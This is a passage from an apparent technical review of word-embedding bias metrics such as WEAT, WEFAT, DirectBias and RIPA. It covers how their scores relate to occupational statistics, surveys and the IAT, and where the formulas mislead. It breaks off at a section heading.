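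They agree less about ethnicity and religion than about gender. The correlation between the WEAT statistic and RND is 0.61 for gender, 0.32 for ethnicity and −0.25 for religion. Badilla and colleagues suggest this is expected because researchers designed most of the metrics with gender in mind.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021) made a smaller comparison, applying several metrics to two English and two Hindi embeddings. WEAT ranked the Google News vectors as the most biased, followed by the English vectors from a translation system, a general Hindi embedding and the translation system's Hindi vectors. RNSB gave the exact opposite order. This is weak evidence on its own, because an exact reversal of four items has a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random, and a test in Hindi can't use the same words as one in English. It is consistent with WEFE's rankings,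 which also cast doubt on using a single metric to compare embeddings.

### How much the agreement confirms

The correlations from 2016 are strong evidence that the order of the occupations is not an accident of one text or one training program. The word2vec vectors came from a news archive and the GloVe vectors from a crawl of the web, and the two programs train their vectors differently, yet the order was similar in both. Bolukbasi and colleagues draw this conclusion from their correlation of 0.81, and Caliskan's higher figures on a different list of jobs support it.

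The evidence is not fully independent, because both embeddings are trained on English text and use only which words occur together. Any distortion common to this kind of training would appear in both. Writers in both sources may also share habits that have little to do with gender stereotypes. For example, if people write "she" more often in texts about schools and hospitals, words typical of those places could end up closer to "she" even if no one considers them feminine.

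The agreement is much weaker evidence that the metrics measure what they are supposed to. Projecting a word on the she–he line is almost the same operation as subtracting its average cosine similarity to one set of gendered words from its average similarity to the other, so success with one method adds little support for the other. Testing the metrics requires comparing them with something outside the embedding, such as the crowd's ratings of occupations, with which Bolukbasi's projections correlated at only 0.51.

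## Do the associations reflect attitudes or facts about the world?

The associations reflect both, and the score alone can't separate the two. In GloVe, occupations lean towards the gender that makes up most of their workforce, and the match is so close that Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "simply veridical". But where a job's stereotype overstates or understates its actual share of women, embeddings tend to err in the same direction. The match with the Implicit Association Test (IAT) doesn't settle the question, partly because psychologists disagree about what IAT scores mean.

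### How WEFAT compares scores with statistics

WEAT compares two sets of target words with each other. The Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), from the same 2016 draft, uses only one set and compares each word with a number from outside the embedding, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. With female words in $A$ and male words in $B$, each word $w$ gets the adjusted association score introduced above:

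$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)}{\underset{x\in A\cup B}{\text{std-dev}}\,\cos(w,x)}$$

WEFAT's numerator is WEAT's association score. WEAT divides by the variation between target words, but WEFAT divides by the variation in a single word's cosines with the gendered words. Suppose a word has cosines of 0.22 with two female words and 0.20 with two male words. The difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the score is 2. A second word has cosines of 0.4 and 0.2 with the female words and 0.1 with both male words. Its average difference is ten times as large, but it scores only 1.63 because its cosines with the two female words differ.

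Caliskan-Islam and colleagues then fit a straight line that predicts the outside number, $p_w$, from the score. The null hypothesis is that the two are unrelated. They do not reshuffle target words, because there is no second set to exchange them with.

### Fifty occupations and fifty names

For 50 occupations in GloVe, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to American labour statistics for 2015, so a straight line accounts for 81% of the variation in those percentages. For 50 first names that both women and men use, such as "Kelly", "Jamie" and "Jesse", the correlation with the percentage of women among people with that name was 0.84, which accounts for 71% of the variation. Both correlations were statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁸ for occupations and 10⁻¹³ for names. But the embedding alone doesn't give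 the percentages, because fitting the line requires knowing them first.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used job titles shortened to a single word and called them the 50 "most relevant" occupations without saying how they judged relevance. Some of the words are vague, such as "worker", "specialist" and "officer". Others only make sense with the rest of the title, such as "hygienist" and "practitioner", which probably stand for dental hygienists and nurse practitioners.

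Caliskan-Islam and colleagues grouped names from the 1990 census into ten-point bands by the percentage of people with each name who were women, then took the most popular names from every band. This makes the test harder than one on ordinary names, most of which belong almost entirely to one gender. Some names, such as "Will", are also everyday words, and their vectors mix both uses, so the researchers averaged the vectors of all the names and dropped the 20% of names furthest from that average. This rule doesn't use gender, so it can't directly favour names that fit the hypothesis, but the draft doesn't give the correlation with all the names included.

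*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupations with UK employment statistics and found a weaker correlation of 0.57, although it later gives the figure as 53%. If both lists were random samples of occupations, the margins of error would be about 0.37 to 0.72 for the British result and 0.83 to 0.94 for the American one, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The British study used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, different gendered words and a slightly different score. Any of these could have lowered the correlation, so the American figure of 0.90 may not hold for other combinations of vectors, occupations and word lists.

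### Three readings of one score

"Nurse" leans female in both embeddings, for at least three possible reasons. Writers may think of nursing as women's work, which would be prejudice. Most nurses are women, so writers who describe real nurses will usually write "she", which would be accurate information. "Nurse" is also a verb for breastfeeding, so part of the lean may come from that meaning rather than from the occupation. All three push the score in the same direction, and the embedding records only their combined effect.

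A word's other meanings can also make a mostly female occupation appear male. "Secretary" is among the most male-associated occupations in Sutton and colleagues' list, probably because encyclopedias and news agencies write so much about secretaries of state and secretaries-general.

The test of mathematics and arts shows that whether an association counts as a stereotype or a fact depends heavily on what it is compared with. The test uses the same 16 gendered words as WEFAT and the same numerator in its score. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call the results for "algebra" and "poetry" a stereotype after comparing them with a psychological experiment, and call the results for "plumber" and "librarian" veridical after comparing them with labour statistics. Someone could instead compare the school subjects with the share of women among mathematics graduates, and the occupations with a survey of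 stereotypes. The results could match the data in both cases, because people's beliefs about jobs partly follow from who does them.

### Separating stereotypes from job statistics

To tell the readings apart, one needs cases where the facts and the stereotype diverge. Garg, Schiebinger, Jurafsky and Zou looked for them in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. In the Google News vectors, the share of women in an occupation in 2015 accounted for 50% of the variance in its gender score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. (A later review, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, gives the correlation as 0.50, apparently by mistaking the squared figure for the plain one.)

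Garg's team also examined the occupations for which they had the crowd's stereotype ratings from the Bolukbasi study. These ratings match the embedding's scores better than the job statistics do, explaining 66% of the variance against 45% in the published version. To test whether the ratings and the embedding have something in common that the job statistics don't capture, the team predicted each from the job statistics and compared the errors, which had a correlation of 0.81. If two jobs employ the same share of women but people think of one as more feminine, the embedding tends to place that one closer to the female words.

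The 2017 preprint instead put both predictors into one regression. The crowd's ratings remained significant and the job statistics did not (p > 0.2). The two predictors are so strongly correlated that a regression has trouble separating their effects, so this result doesn't show that job statistics are irrelevant.

This is the best evidence that the scores reflect more than employment figures, but it doesn't prove prejudice. People in the news are not a random sample of the workforce, and the dancers or judges a newspaper covers may include more women, or fewer, than the profession as a whole. Crowd workers may have formed their impressions from the same coverage. The embedding could then agree with the stereotype while accurately describing the people journalists write about.

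Garg and colleagues also used embeddings trained on American books and other texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. The gender scores of occupations correlated with census figures in every decade, though in the decade with the weakest correlation, the census figures explained only 12% of the variance. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards zero as more women entered these occupations. The comparison across occupations within a decade is stronger evidence than this trend, because two series that both rise over a few decades will correlate whatever the cause.

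Two other results suggest that the associations reflect more than facts about the world. In all the historical embeddings, occupations with equal numbers of women and men still lay closer to the male words. The scores were also related to people's ratings of how masculine or feminine 230 adjectives are, which come from surveys in 1977 and 1990 and have no census equivalent. This relationship was weak, explaining as little as 10% of the variance. An adjective's score can also change because its meaning changes. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was not in the top hundred in 1990. Between those dates, it went from being a catch-all diagnosis for women to a general word.

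### Do embeddings match surveys of beliefs?

Joseph and Morgan made a broader comparison in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* They asked 247 people about 57 kinds of person, such as "doctor", "thug" and "daughter", on 17 dimensions that included gender, age, race, goodness and power. They then used several scoring methods to try to recover the answers from 12 embeddings.

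Across all combinations, the average correlation between embedding and survey was only 0.32. The correlation depended more on the dimension than on the embedding or formula, and it was far higher for gender than for race. This seems to be mainly because the survey answers varied more from one identity to another on gender. People rated the gender of a "lady" very differently from that of a "boss", but most of the 57 identities have no strong association with race. Joseph and Morgan expect that a list of heavily racialised but ungendered identities might reverse the result.

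For single beliefs, they checked whether the embedding put pairs of identities in the same order as the survey, for instance whether a boy is younger than a banker. With the best method for each dimension, 75% of these orderings were right, compared with 50% by guessing. Nearly all were right at the extremes of a dimension, but results in the middle were erratic. For example, the vectors captured how strongly people associate "thug" and "criminal" with Black Americans, but not how strongly they associate "liberal" with them. Embeddings therefore reflect strong, widely shared beliefs fairly well, but mild or disputed beliefs poorly.

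The survey can't separate attitudes from facts either. Respondents answered the gender question on a scale from "Always male" to "Always female", so they were estimating who holds a role, not who should. Someone who answers that nurses are nearly always female may be reporting a fact without approving of it.

### Other countries and languages

If the associations reflect conditions in a society, they should differ between societies. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues trained separate embeddings on English-language tweets from 99 countries, the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. They measured how strongly themed lists of words were associated with women rather than men in each place and compared the results with official statistics.

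Words about government were more strongly associated with women in countries where women had more political power. This association explained 28% of the variance in an index of political empowerment. Among the American regions, words about threats, such as "dangerous" and "toxic", were more strongly associated with women where women earned less relative to men, and this association explained 51% of the variance. Four lists of random words never explained more than 9% of the variance in any international statistic.

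The first result fits the factual reading, since people tweeting about a female minister will write "she". The second has no such simple explanation. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men assert dominance where they feel their masculinity is threatened. But they compared many word lists with many statistics, so some striking matches would turn up by chance. They also used a fifth of the places to choose the best words from each list, then included those places in the final calculation, which inflates the figures somewhat. They make no claim about causes. English tweets are also a poor sample of what people write in most of the 99 countries.

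Results from Japan are weaker. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained an embedding for each year of the twentieth century and analysed those up to 1998. Across 18 occupations, the gender score had a correlation of 0.36 with women's share of the workforce (13% of the variance). This figure pools all occupations and census years, so it mostly doesn't show whether a job's score changed when its workforce did. When each occupation was followed separately, none of the 18 gave a significant result, though each had at most nine census years of data. The list also includes "geisha", an occupation that is female by definition.

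Words for work and politics became more male until 1945 and more female afterwards, while words for the home stayed female throughout. The reversal coincided with the reforms of the American-led occupation, which gave women the vote. Sakai and colleagues say they can't tell whether it was caused by the reforms, women's entry into public life or a wider change in how people wrote. For the earlier trend, they suggest, among other explanations, that nationalist and military publications made up more of the text. If so, the change in subject matter would have changed the score even if writers' attitudes had stayed the same.

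Differences between languages further complicate the view that the associations reflect facts about the world. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied translated versions of Caliskan's three gender tests to Wikipedia in 82 languages and web pages in 75. The stereotypes were stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries. This would be surprising if the associations simply weakened as women gained access to education and paid work. But the associations could still reflect facts if women's and men's choices of field differ more in richer countries, so the result doesn't settle the question.

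### What does a match with the IAT establish?

A match between embedding and human results shows that text contains an association that people also display when they sort words under time pressure. It doesn't show how the association got into the text or into people. People may write what they already believe, or learn the association from what they read, or both they and their texts may reflect who does which job. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues propose the second explanation as a new null hypothesis, under which researchers should check whether learning the language is enough to explain a prejudice before looking for other causes. Their experiments show that this explanation is possible but don't test it, because they don't study people learning from language.

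There is some evidence that embeddings resemble the IAT more than they resemble what people say openly. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues of 20 social groups, including Muslims, Christians and the unemployed. In both the embedding and the IAT, groups associated with warmth also tended to be associated with competence, whereas a well-known theory of stereotypes holds that groups seen as warm are not generally seen as competent.

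The summary that *Science* printed with the article by Caliskan and colleagues gives a practical reason to care about the match, which is that the IAT "has predictive value". How well the IAT predicts behaviour is disputed. As explained above, people's scores from two sittings correlate at only about 0.50, which limits how well a single score could predict anything. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give different estimates for behaviour towards racial groups. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) found an average correlation of 0.24 between race IATs and behaviour or judgments. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) found 0.15 and concluded that the IAT predicted no better than asking people about their attitudes. These correlations correspond to about 6% and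 2% of the variance in behaviour.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that the gap came mostly from which results each team had included, since Oswald's team had counted many for which no theory predicted a correlation. They also argued that even the lower figure matters, because a small effect can apply to many people at once or to the same person repeatedly. This is a reasonable defence of the IAT as a measure of groups, but in making it they concede that the test predicts little about what an individual will do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's IAT scores didn't predict how well they cooperated.

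The dispute over the IAT affects WEAT less than it might seem, because WEAT matches the average IAT results of groups, which are much more stable than individual scores. But one can't argue that an embedding will cause discrimination because it matches the IAT and the IAT predicts discrimination. The IAT predicts discrimination only weakly, and it does so for people, not software.

### Which harm does a score measure?

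Whether an association reflects attitudes or facts doesn't determine whether it does harm. For example, a program that ranks job applicants could unfairly put women lower for engineering posts because of an accurate association between engineering and men, who make up most engineers.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, found that researchers seldom spell out this step. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings, and distinguished two main kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of jobs, credit or other resources. Representational harm is the demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group, or a failure to recognise that it exists. They counted how many papers gave each harm as a reason for the work and how many proposed a way to measure or reduce it:

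| Concern | Papers giving it as a reason | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with features of a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify a measure of stereotyping by its imagined effects, such as on résumé screening, without measuring those effects. They quote Bolukbasi's warning that "blatantly sexist" embeddings could introduce bias into real systems as one example. They also criticise papers for neglecting research outside computing, but treat WEAT as an exception because it builds on social psychology. They recommend that authors state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They regard stereotyping as harmful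 in its own right, so a score that measures only stereotyping can be justified without appealing to hypothetical effects on hiring.

Both methods also leave out anyone who is neither a woman nor a man. DirectBias and WEFAT can only place a word on a line between female and male words. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they use only two genders, for what they call technical reasons, and that they mix words for sex, such as "female", with words for gender, such as "woman". Adding words for a third group would not be enough, because the obvious pronoun, "they", has a single vector in these embeddings, which would mostly reflect its use for groups of people and things rather than for one nonbinary person.

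## When do the formulas give a misleading score?

WEAT and DirectBias are better at detecting a bias than at measuring its size. WEAT's effect size can reach its maximum when two words barely differ, and it can be zero when every word in the test leans strongly towards one gender. DirectBias can be misleading if the word pairs used to define its gender direction give inconsistent directions. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, and Schröder and colleagues showed mathematically when such errors occur. Some of their proofs assume conditions that real embeddings only partly meet.

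### Attribute words with vectors of different lengths

Training compresses a large table of co-occurrence statistics into vectors. GloVe does this explicitly, and Levy and Goldberg proved in another 2014 paper that skip-gram with negative sampling does it implicitly. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased with respect to "he" and "she" if its table entry with "he" equals its entry with "she". If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, such a word has the same dot product with both.

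WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 1 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths 2 and 2.5. The cosines are 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 and 1/(2 × 2.5) = 0.20. The neutral word therefore gets an association score of 0.05, twice the average gap between mathematics and arts in GloVe, even though it is equally associated with both attribute words in the text.

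Earlier research found that the squared length of a word's vector is roughly linear in the logarithm of the word's frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT scores a neutral word as neutral only if the two attribute words are equally common. Their proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, that a word's second vector, for its role as a neighbour, is a fixed multiple of its main one, and that length depends only on frequency. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions can't exactly reproduce a table for hundreds of thousands of words, so the result is a tendency in real embeddings rather than a strict rule.

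The same arithmetic can hide a bias. If the dot product with the longer vector rises from 1 to 1.25, both cosines are 0.25 and the score is zero, even though the word is now more closely associated with one attribute word than the other. The error is smaller in a full WEAT, which subtracts one target set's scores from the other's. If all target words have the same error, it cancels out. It distorts the result only if one set is more closely related than the other to gendered words in general.

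### One target word on each side

Ethayarajh and colleagues' other proof needs no assumptions about training. If each target set contains a single word, with association scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard deviation of the two scores is half the distance between them, so

$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm 2$$

The effect size is always 2 or −2, and only its sign depends on the words. In the two-dimensional example, "engineer" has an association score of 0.336 and "nurse" one of −0.336. Making both scores ten times smaller changes nothing:

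| | Engineer | Nurse | Difference | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.336 | −0.336 | 0.672 | 0.336 | 2 |
| One tenth of them | 0.0336 | −0.0336 | 0.0672 | 0.0336 | 2 |

With the standard deviation from Caliskan's code, the value would be 1.41 in both rows. If the two words had exactly the same score, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no result.

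All of Caliskan's ten tests have at least six words in each target set, so none reaches the maximum automatically. But the effect size doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, however many words a test uses. Dividing all 16 scores in the test of careers and family by ten would leave its effect size at 1.81.

### Doors and curtains

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared pairs of everyday words using different attribute words to show how easily someone could manipulate the test. A positive statistic means the first target word is closer to the first attribute word.

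| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p | Their reading of the first target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | more male |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2 | 0 | more male |
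| dog, cat | actress, actor | −0.075 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0 | more female |

"Door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "woman" and "man". For "dog" and "cat", a test statistic of just 0.001 produces the maximum effect size.

Two words can't produce a meaningful p-value, though Ethayarajh and colleagues call the results with a p-value of 0 highly significant. Two words can be divided only in the original way or in reverse, so Caliskan's formula gives 0 whenever the statistic is positive and 0.5 whenever it is negative. The "inconclusive" results also depend on word order. If the researchers had listed "boyish" before "girlish", the test would have shown "door" as more male with an effect size of 2, in agreement with the result for "masculine" and "feminine".

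The demonstration is a good reason not to run WEAT on single words. It is weaker evidence against tests with eight or more words on each side, where one odd word has less influence and a reversal would require most of the words to change places. The problem is also visible in the test statistics, though not in the effect sizes, since a test statistic of 0.001 is weak evidence that dogs are feminine.

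### Comparable and trustworthy scores

Schröder and colleagues start from what a bias score should do and check whether each metric does it. They published their theorems in the 2021 draft and again in the 2024 paper *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. They propose two requirements:

- A score is magnitude-comparable if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the attribute words. Otherwise, 0.3 could be near the maximum in one embedding and far below it in another.
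- A score is unbiased-trustworthy if it takes the value for "no bias" when every target word is equally close to both attribute sets, and only then.

None of the scores they tested from the two 2016 methods meets both:

| Score | Comparable | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Association score of one word | no | yes |
| WEAT effect size | yes | no |
| DirectBias | yes | no |

An association score of zero always means that a word's average cosines with the two attribute sets are equal. But the sizes of scores from different embeddings aren't directly comparable, because each score is the word's cosine with the gender direction multiplied by the distance between the two attribute averages. In the two-dimensional example, "he" and "she" are 1.2 apart, so no word can score above 1.2. In an embedding where they are 0.6 apart, "nurse" could make the same angle with the gender direction and score −0.168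 instead of −0.336.

Schröder and colleagues measured this distance in ten language models with 25 pairs of gendered words, and it ranged from 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 in XLNet. The XLNet figure can't be correct under their definition, because averages of vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. They may have forgotten to scale the vectors, which would affect the other figures too. Without XLNet, the largest distance is 1.123, still more than five times the smallest.

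Bias scores must at least share a range to be comparable. DirectBias meets this requirement because it always lies between 0 and 1, but Mirzaev and colleagues found that the score falls as the number of dimensions rises. The same score can therefore represent different amounts of bias in embeddings with different numbers of dimensions.

### Why the effect size can't exceed 2

Suppose each target set has the same number of words. If one set's mean score lies $\delta$ above the overall mean, the other's lies $\delta$ below it, so the means are $2\delta$ apart. The variance of all the scores, which is the square of their standard deviation, is the sum of $\delta^2$ and the average variance within the two sets, $v$. This gives

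$$d=\frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2+v}}\le 2$$

Schröder and colleagues derive the same limit. The effect size is exactly 2 only if $v$ is zero, meaning that all words within each set have the same score, whatever the two scores are. If every word in one set scored 0.30 and every word in the other 0.29, the effect size would be 2, even though all the words lean the same way by nearly the same amount.

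A stronger bias can lower the effect size. If two male-leaning jobs both score 0.10 and two female-leaning jobs both score −0.10, the effect size is 2. If one of the male-leaning jobs then moves to 0.50, the gap between the means doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, but the effect size falls to 1.63 because the two male-leaning jobs now have different scores.

Schröder and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on a short and a longer list of job titles. The association scores clearly separated stereotypically male and female jobs in the short list but did not quite separate them in the longer one, yet the effect size was higher for the longer list.

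Their earlier example from BERT is more dramatic but can't be right as described. The effect size for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist" was 1.73. Replacing "sociologist" with "nurse", which leaned further towards the female words, supposedly changed it to −0.09. A negative value would mean that the female jobs had a higher average score than the male ones, but this replacement can only lower the female jobs' average.

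The effect size can also be zero when every word is biased. Suppose each target set contains two words, one scoring 0.30 and the other −0.20. The two sets have the same mean, so the effect size is 0. In a perfectly fair embedding, where every word scores zero, the effect size is undefined because its denominator, the standard deviation, is also zero.

WEAT measures whether two particular sets of words differ, and in the example they don't, so the score is correct for that comparison. A score near zero becomes misleading when someone takes it as proof that an embedding is fair, for instance after trying to remove its bias.

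### When the principal component points the wrong way

DirectBias is only as good as its gender direction. To show how badly the direction can go wrong, Schröder and colleagues constructed an example with two pairs of words in two dimensions. With simple numbers, it looks like this:

| | Female word | Male word | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | (2, −4) |
| Second pair | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |

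Both male words lie to the right of their female partners, but one lies above its partner and the other lies below. The average of the two differences is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. But the principal component is the direction with the largest sum of squared overlaps with the differences. That sum is 2² + 2² = 8 for the first axis and 4² + 4² = 32 for the second, so the gender direction becomes (0, 1).

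A word at (1, 0) is closer to the male word than to the female word in both pairs. Its association score is 0.89 in favour of the male words, but its DirectBias is 0. A word at (0, 1) has an association score of 0 and a DirectBias of 1, the maximum.

DirectBias clearly misses a bias in the first word. It is less clear that the bias it reports in the second word is false. The word at (0, 1) counts as neutral only because the two pairs cancel out. The first pair places it firmly on the female side, and the second places it equally far on the male side.

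Schröder and colleagues call this an extreme case, and the ten pairs in the Google News vectors are far from it. For each of those pairs, at least 75% of the stereotyped words fell on the side the crowd expected, so the pairs give broadly the same female direction. The risk is greater in BERT, where the differences for most of the 25 pairs were only weakly correlated. Leaving out the two pairs that dominated the component gave a direction that represented the other 23 better. Checking how well the pairs agree before combining them would catch most such problems.

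Schröder and colleagues proposed a score called SAME as a fix in their 2021 draft. For two groups, SAME is the average absolute cosine between the target words and the difference of the two attribute averages. This is DirectBias with that difference in place of the principal component. SAME meets both requirements, and Schröder and colleagues add separate scores for the words' average lean and for how much the words differ in their lean. SAME doesn't solve the problem of dimensions, because it is still an average of absolute cosines.

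### RIPA, a score linked to co-occurrence

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a different replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction of length 1. The direction is calculated from one or more base pairs, much as in the Bolukbasi method, but RIPA leaves the words' vectors at their original lengths.

For skip-gram vectors and a single pair such as $x$ = "woman" and $y$ = "man", RIPA has a direct interpretation:

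$$\text{RIPA}(w)=\frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{\|x-y\|}=K\,\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

Here $p(w\mid x)$ is the probability of finding the word $w$ near $x$, and $K$ is a positive number that depends on $x$ and $y$ but not on $w$. A word that is equally likely near "woman" and near "man" scores zero, however common those two words are. $K$ gets smaller the less related $x$ and $y$ are, so the score doesn't grow just because they are far apart in the vector space. Like the result on word frequency, the formula assumes that the word vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table perfectly.

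For GloVe, the formula includes both the ratio and the two bias terms that training fits to "woman" and "man", so a RIPA of zero does not necessarily mean equal probabilities. Other researchers have conjectured that these terms in practice equal the logarithms of the words' frequencies. If so, the GloVe formula is the same as the one for skip-gram.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that RIPA is also robust, because using "king" and "queen" instead of "man" and "woman" would hardly change it. That is true only if both pairs have nearly the same difference vector. The first component of the ten base pairs explains only about half to 60% of their variance, which suggests that real pairs differ considerably.

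Schröder and colleagues question whether a measure of bias should include vector length. Some software, such as programs that group similar documents, compares vectors by cosine, which ignores length. Averaging unscaled vectors over many words would also give long vectors more weight.

RIPA has no p-value. Whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text, which the vectors don't record. Anyone with the text can directly calculate how much more likely a word is to appear near female words than near male ones, and how uncertain that ratio is. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) did this for Wikipedia with Caliskan's 16 gendered words. "Nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear within ten words of a female word as of a male one.

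If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the numbers of times a word occurs near female and near male words, the logarithm of the ratio has a margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_A}+\frac{1}{f_B}}$$

If a job title appeared 100 times near female words and 25 times near male words in equal amounts of text, the female-to-male ratio would be 4, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.2.

The counts correlated with women's share of each occupation in labour statistics at 0.69, about as well as the skip-gram and GloVe vectors that Valentini and colleagues trained on the same text (both 0.71). The distortion from phrases like "male nurse" seems to matter less when the counts include pronouns and use a wide window. Most occupations had ratios significantly different from 1. When the team instead reshuffled the 16 gendered words and recalculated the skip-gram scores, only the two most female occupations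 had significant scores, because 16 words are too few for such a test.

### Does training amplify the bias in the text?

RIPA made it possible to test whether an embedding is more gendered than its training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's actual RIPA with the value it would have if the vectors perfectly reproduced the text's co-occurrence statistics. They averaged over Bolukbasi's ten pairs, and negative values indicate a female association.

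| Words | In the text | In the vectors | Change in absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 | 0.858 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 | 0.795 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 | −0.077 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 | 0.099 |
| Average size, 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 | 0.197 |
| Average size, 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 | 0.291 |
| Average size, 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

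Stereotyped words were on average nearly 80% more gendered in the vectors than in the text, while neutral words were no more gendered. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to indirect similarity. For example, "nurse" moves towards "she" if the two words share many neighbours, even where they don't occur together. But "doctor" became less gendered, and "architect" switched from slightly female to male.

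The comparison depends on a constant that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate. A different value would scale all the figures for the text by roughly the same factor. This could change the result for neutral words, but it would not remove the contrast between neutral and stereotyped words.

The choice of stereotyped words is a bigger concern. They came from Bolukbasi's analogies, which a program selected for their large gender differences in the Google News vectors. Words that are strongly gendered in one embedding will probably be strongly gendered in another, regardless of the gender difference predicted from the text. Some of the apparent amplification could therefore come from how the words were selected.

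The results also cast doubt on the assumption behind the proofs. If the vectors reproduced the text perfectly, the two columns would be identical, but for "nurse" they differ by a factor of more than five.

### Does WEAT "systematically" overestimate bias?

Ethayarajh and colleagues say they proved that WEAT "systematically overestimates bias", but their proofs support a narrower claim. Unequal vector lengths can make a neutral word look biased, but can also hide a real bias. The score is automatically at its maximum only in tests with one target word on each side, which Caliskan and colleagues never ran.

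They also concede that the frequency problem often goes unnoticed for gender, because words such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" occur about equally often in most texts. This is truer of nouns than of pronouns, since "he" is much more common than "she" in most large collections of English text. It does not apply to lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which don't form natural pairs.

Random words in an embedding often have cosines above zero because the vectors are concentrated in part of the space, and this can distort test results in either direction. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) corrected for this by shifting and rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. They then repeated Caliskan's ten tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance, 10 became significant, and the significance of the other 48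 didn't change.

Results became significant only in language models. In the two static embeddings, the Google News vectors and a smaller GloVe release than Caliskan's, four results lost significance, which gives the charge of overestimation some support. The score on the test of careers and family fell only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.81 in the Google News vectors and from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe, but the Google News results for mathematics and for science were no longer significant.

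The corrected scores may not be better than the uncorrected ones for the Google News vectors. The correction should also have improved the match between cosines and human ratings of similarity. It did so in GloVe, where the correlation on one benchmark rose from 0.48 to 0.59. In the Google News vectors, the correlation rose slightly on one benchmark and fell slightly on two others.

A higher WEAT effect size doesn't necessarily mean more bias, so the score can mislead when it is used to measure how large a bias is. To detect a bias, a test only has to show that two sets of words differ in the expected direction by more than chance would explain. Schröder and colleagues accept high effect sizes as evidence that a bias exists, but they advise against using the scores to rank embeddings or to judge how well a method for removing bias has worked.

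Even when the test correctly detects a difference, it only compares the two sets of target words with each other. The effect size of 1.21 for young and old people's names in GloVe doesn't show whether old people's names lean towards the unpleasant words or just lean less towards the pleasant ones than young people's names do. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) proposes a version of the test that also calculates an effect size for each set of target words, which can distinguish these cases.

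## How far do the scores depend on the chosen words, word frequency and training run?

The gender a single word leans towards often depends on which gendered words a researcher compares it with. In GloVe, it also depends on how common the words are. Scores averaged over many words are steadier. Retraining an embedding on the same text changes most scores only a little, but removing a few well-chosen documents can reverse a WEAT result. The career and family test is the most stable of Caliskan's three gender tests.

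### Changing the base pair

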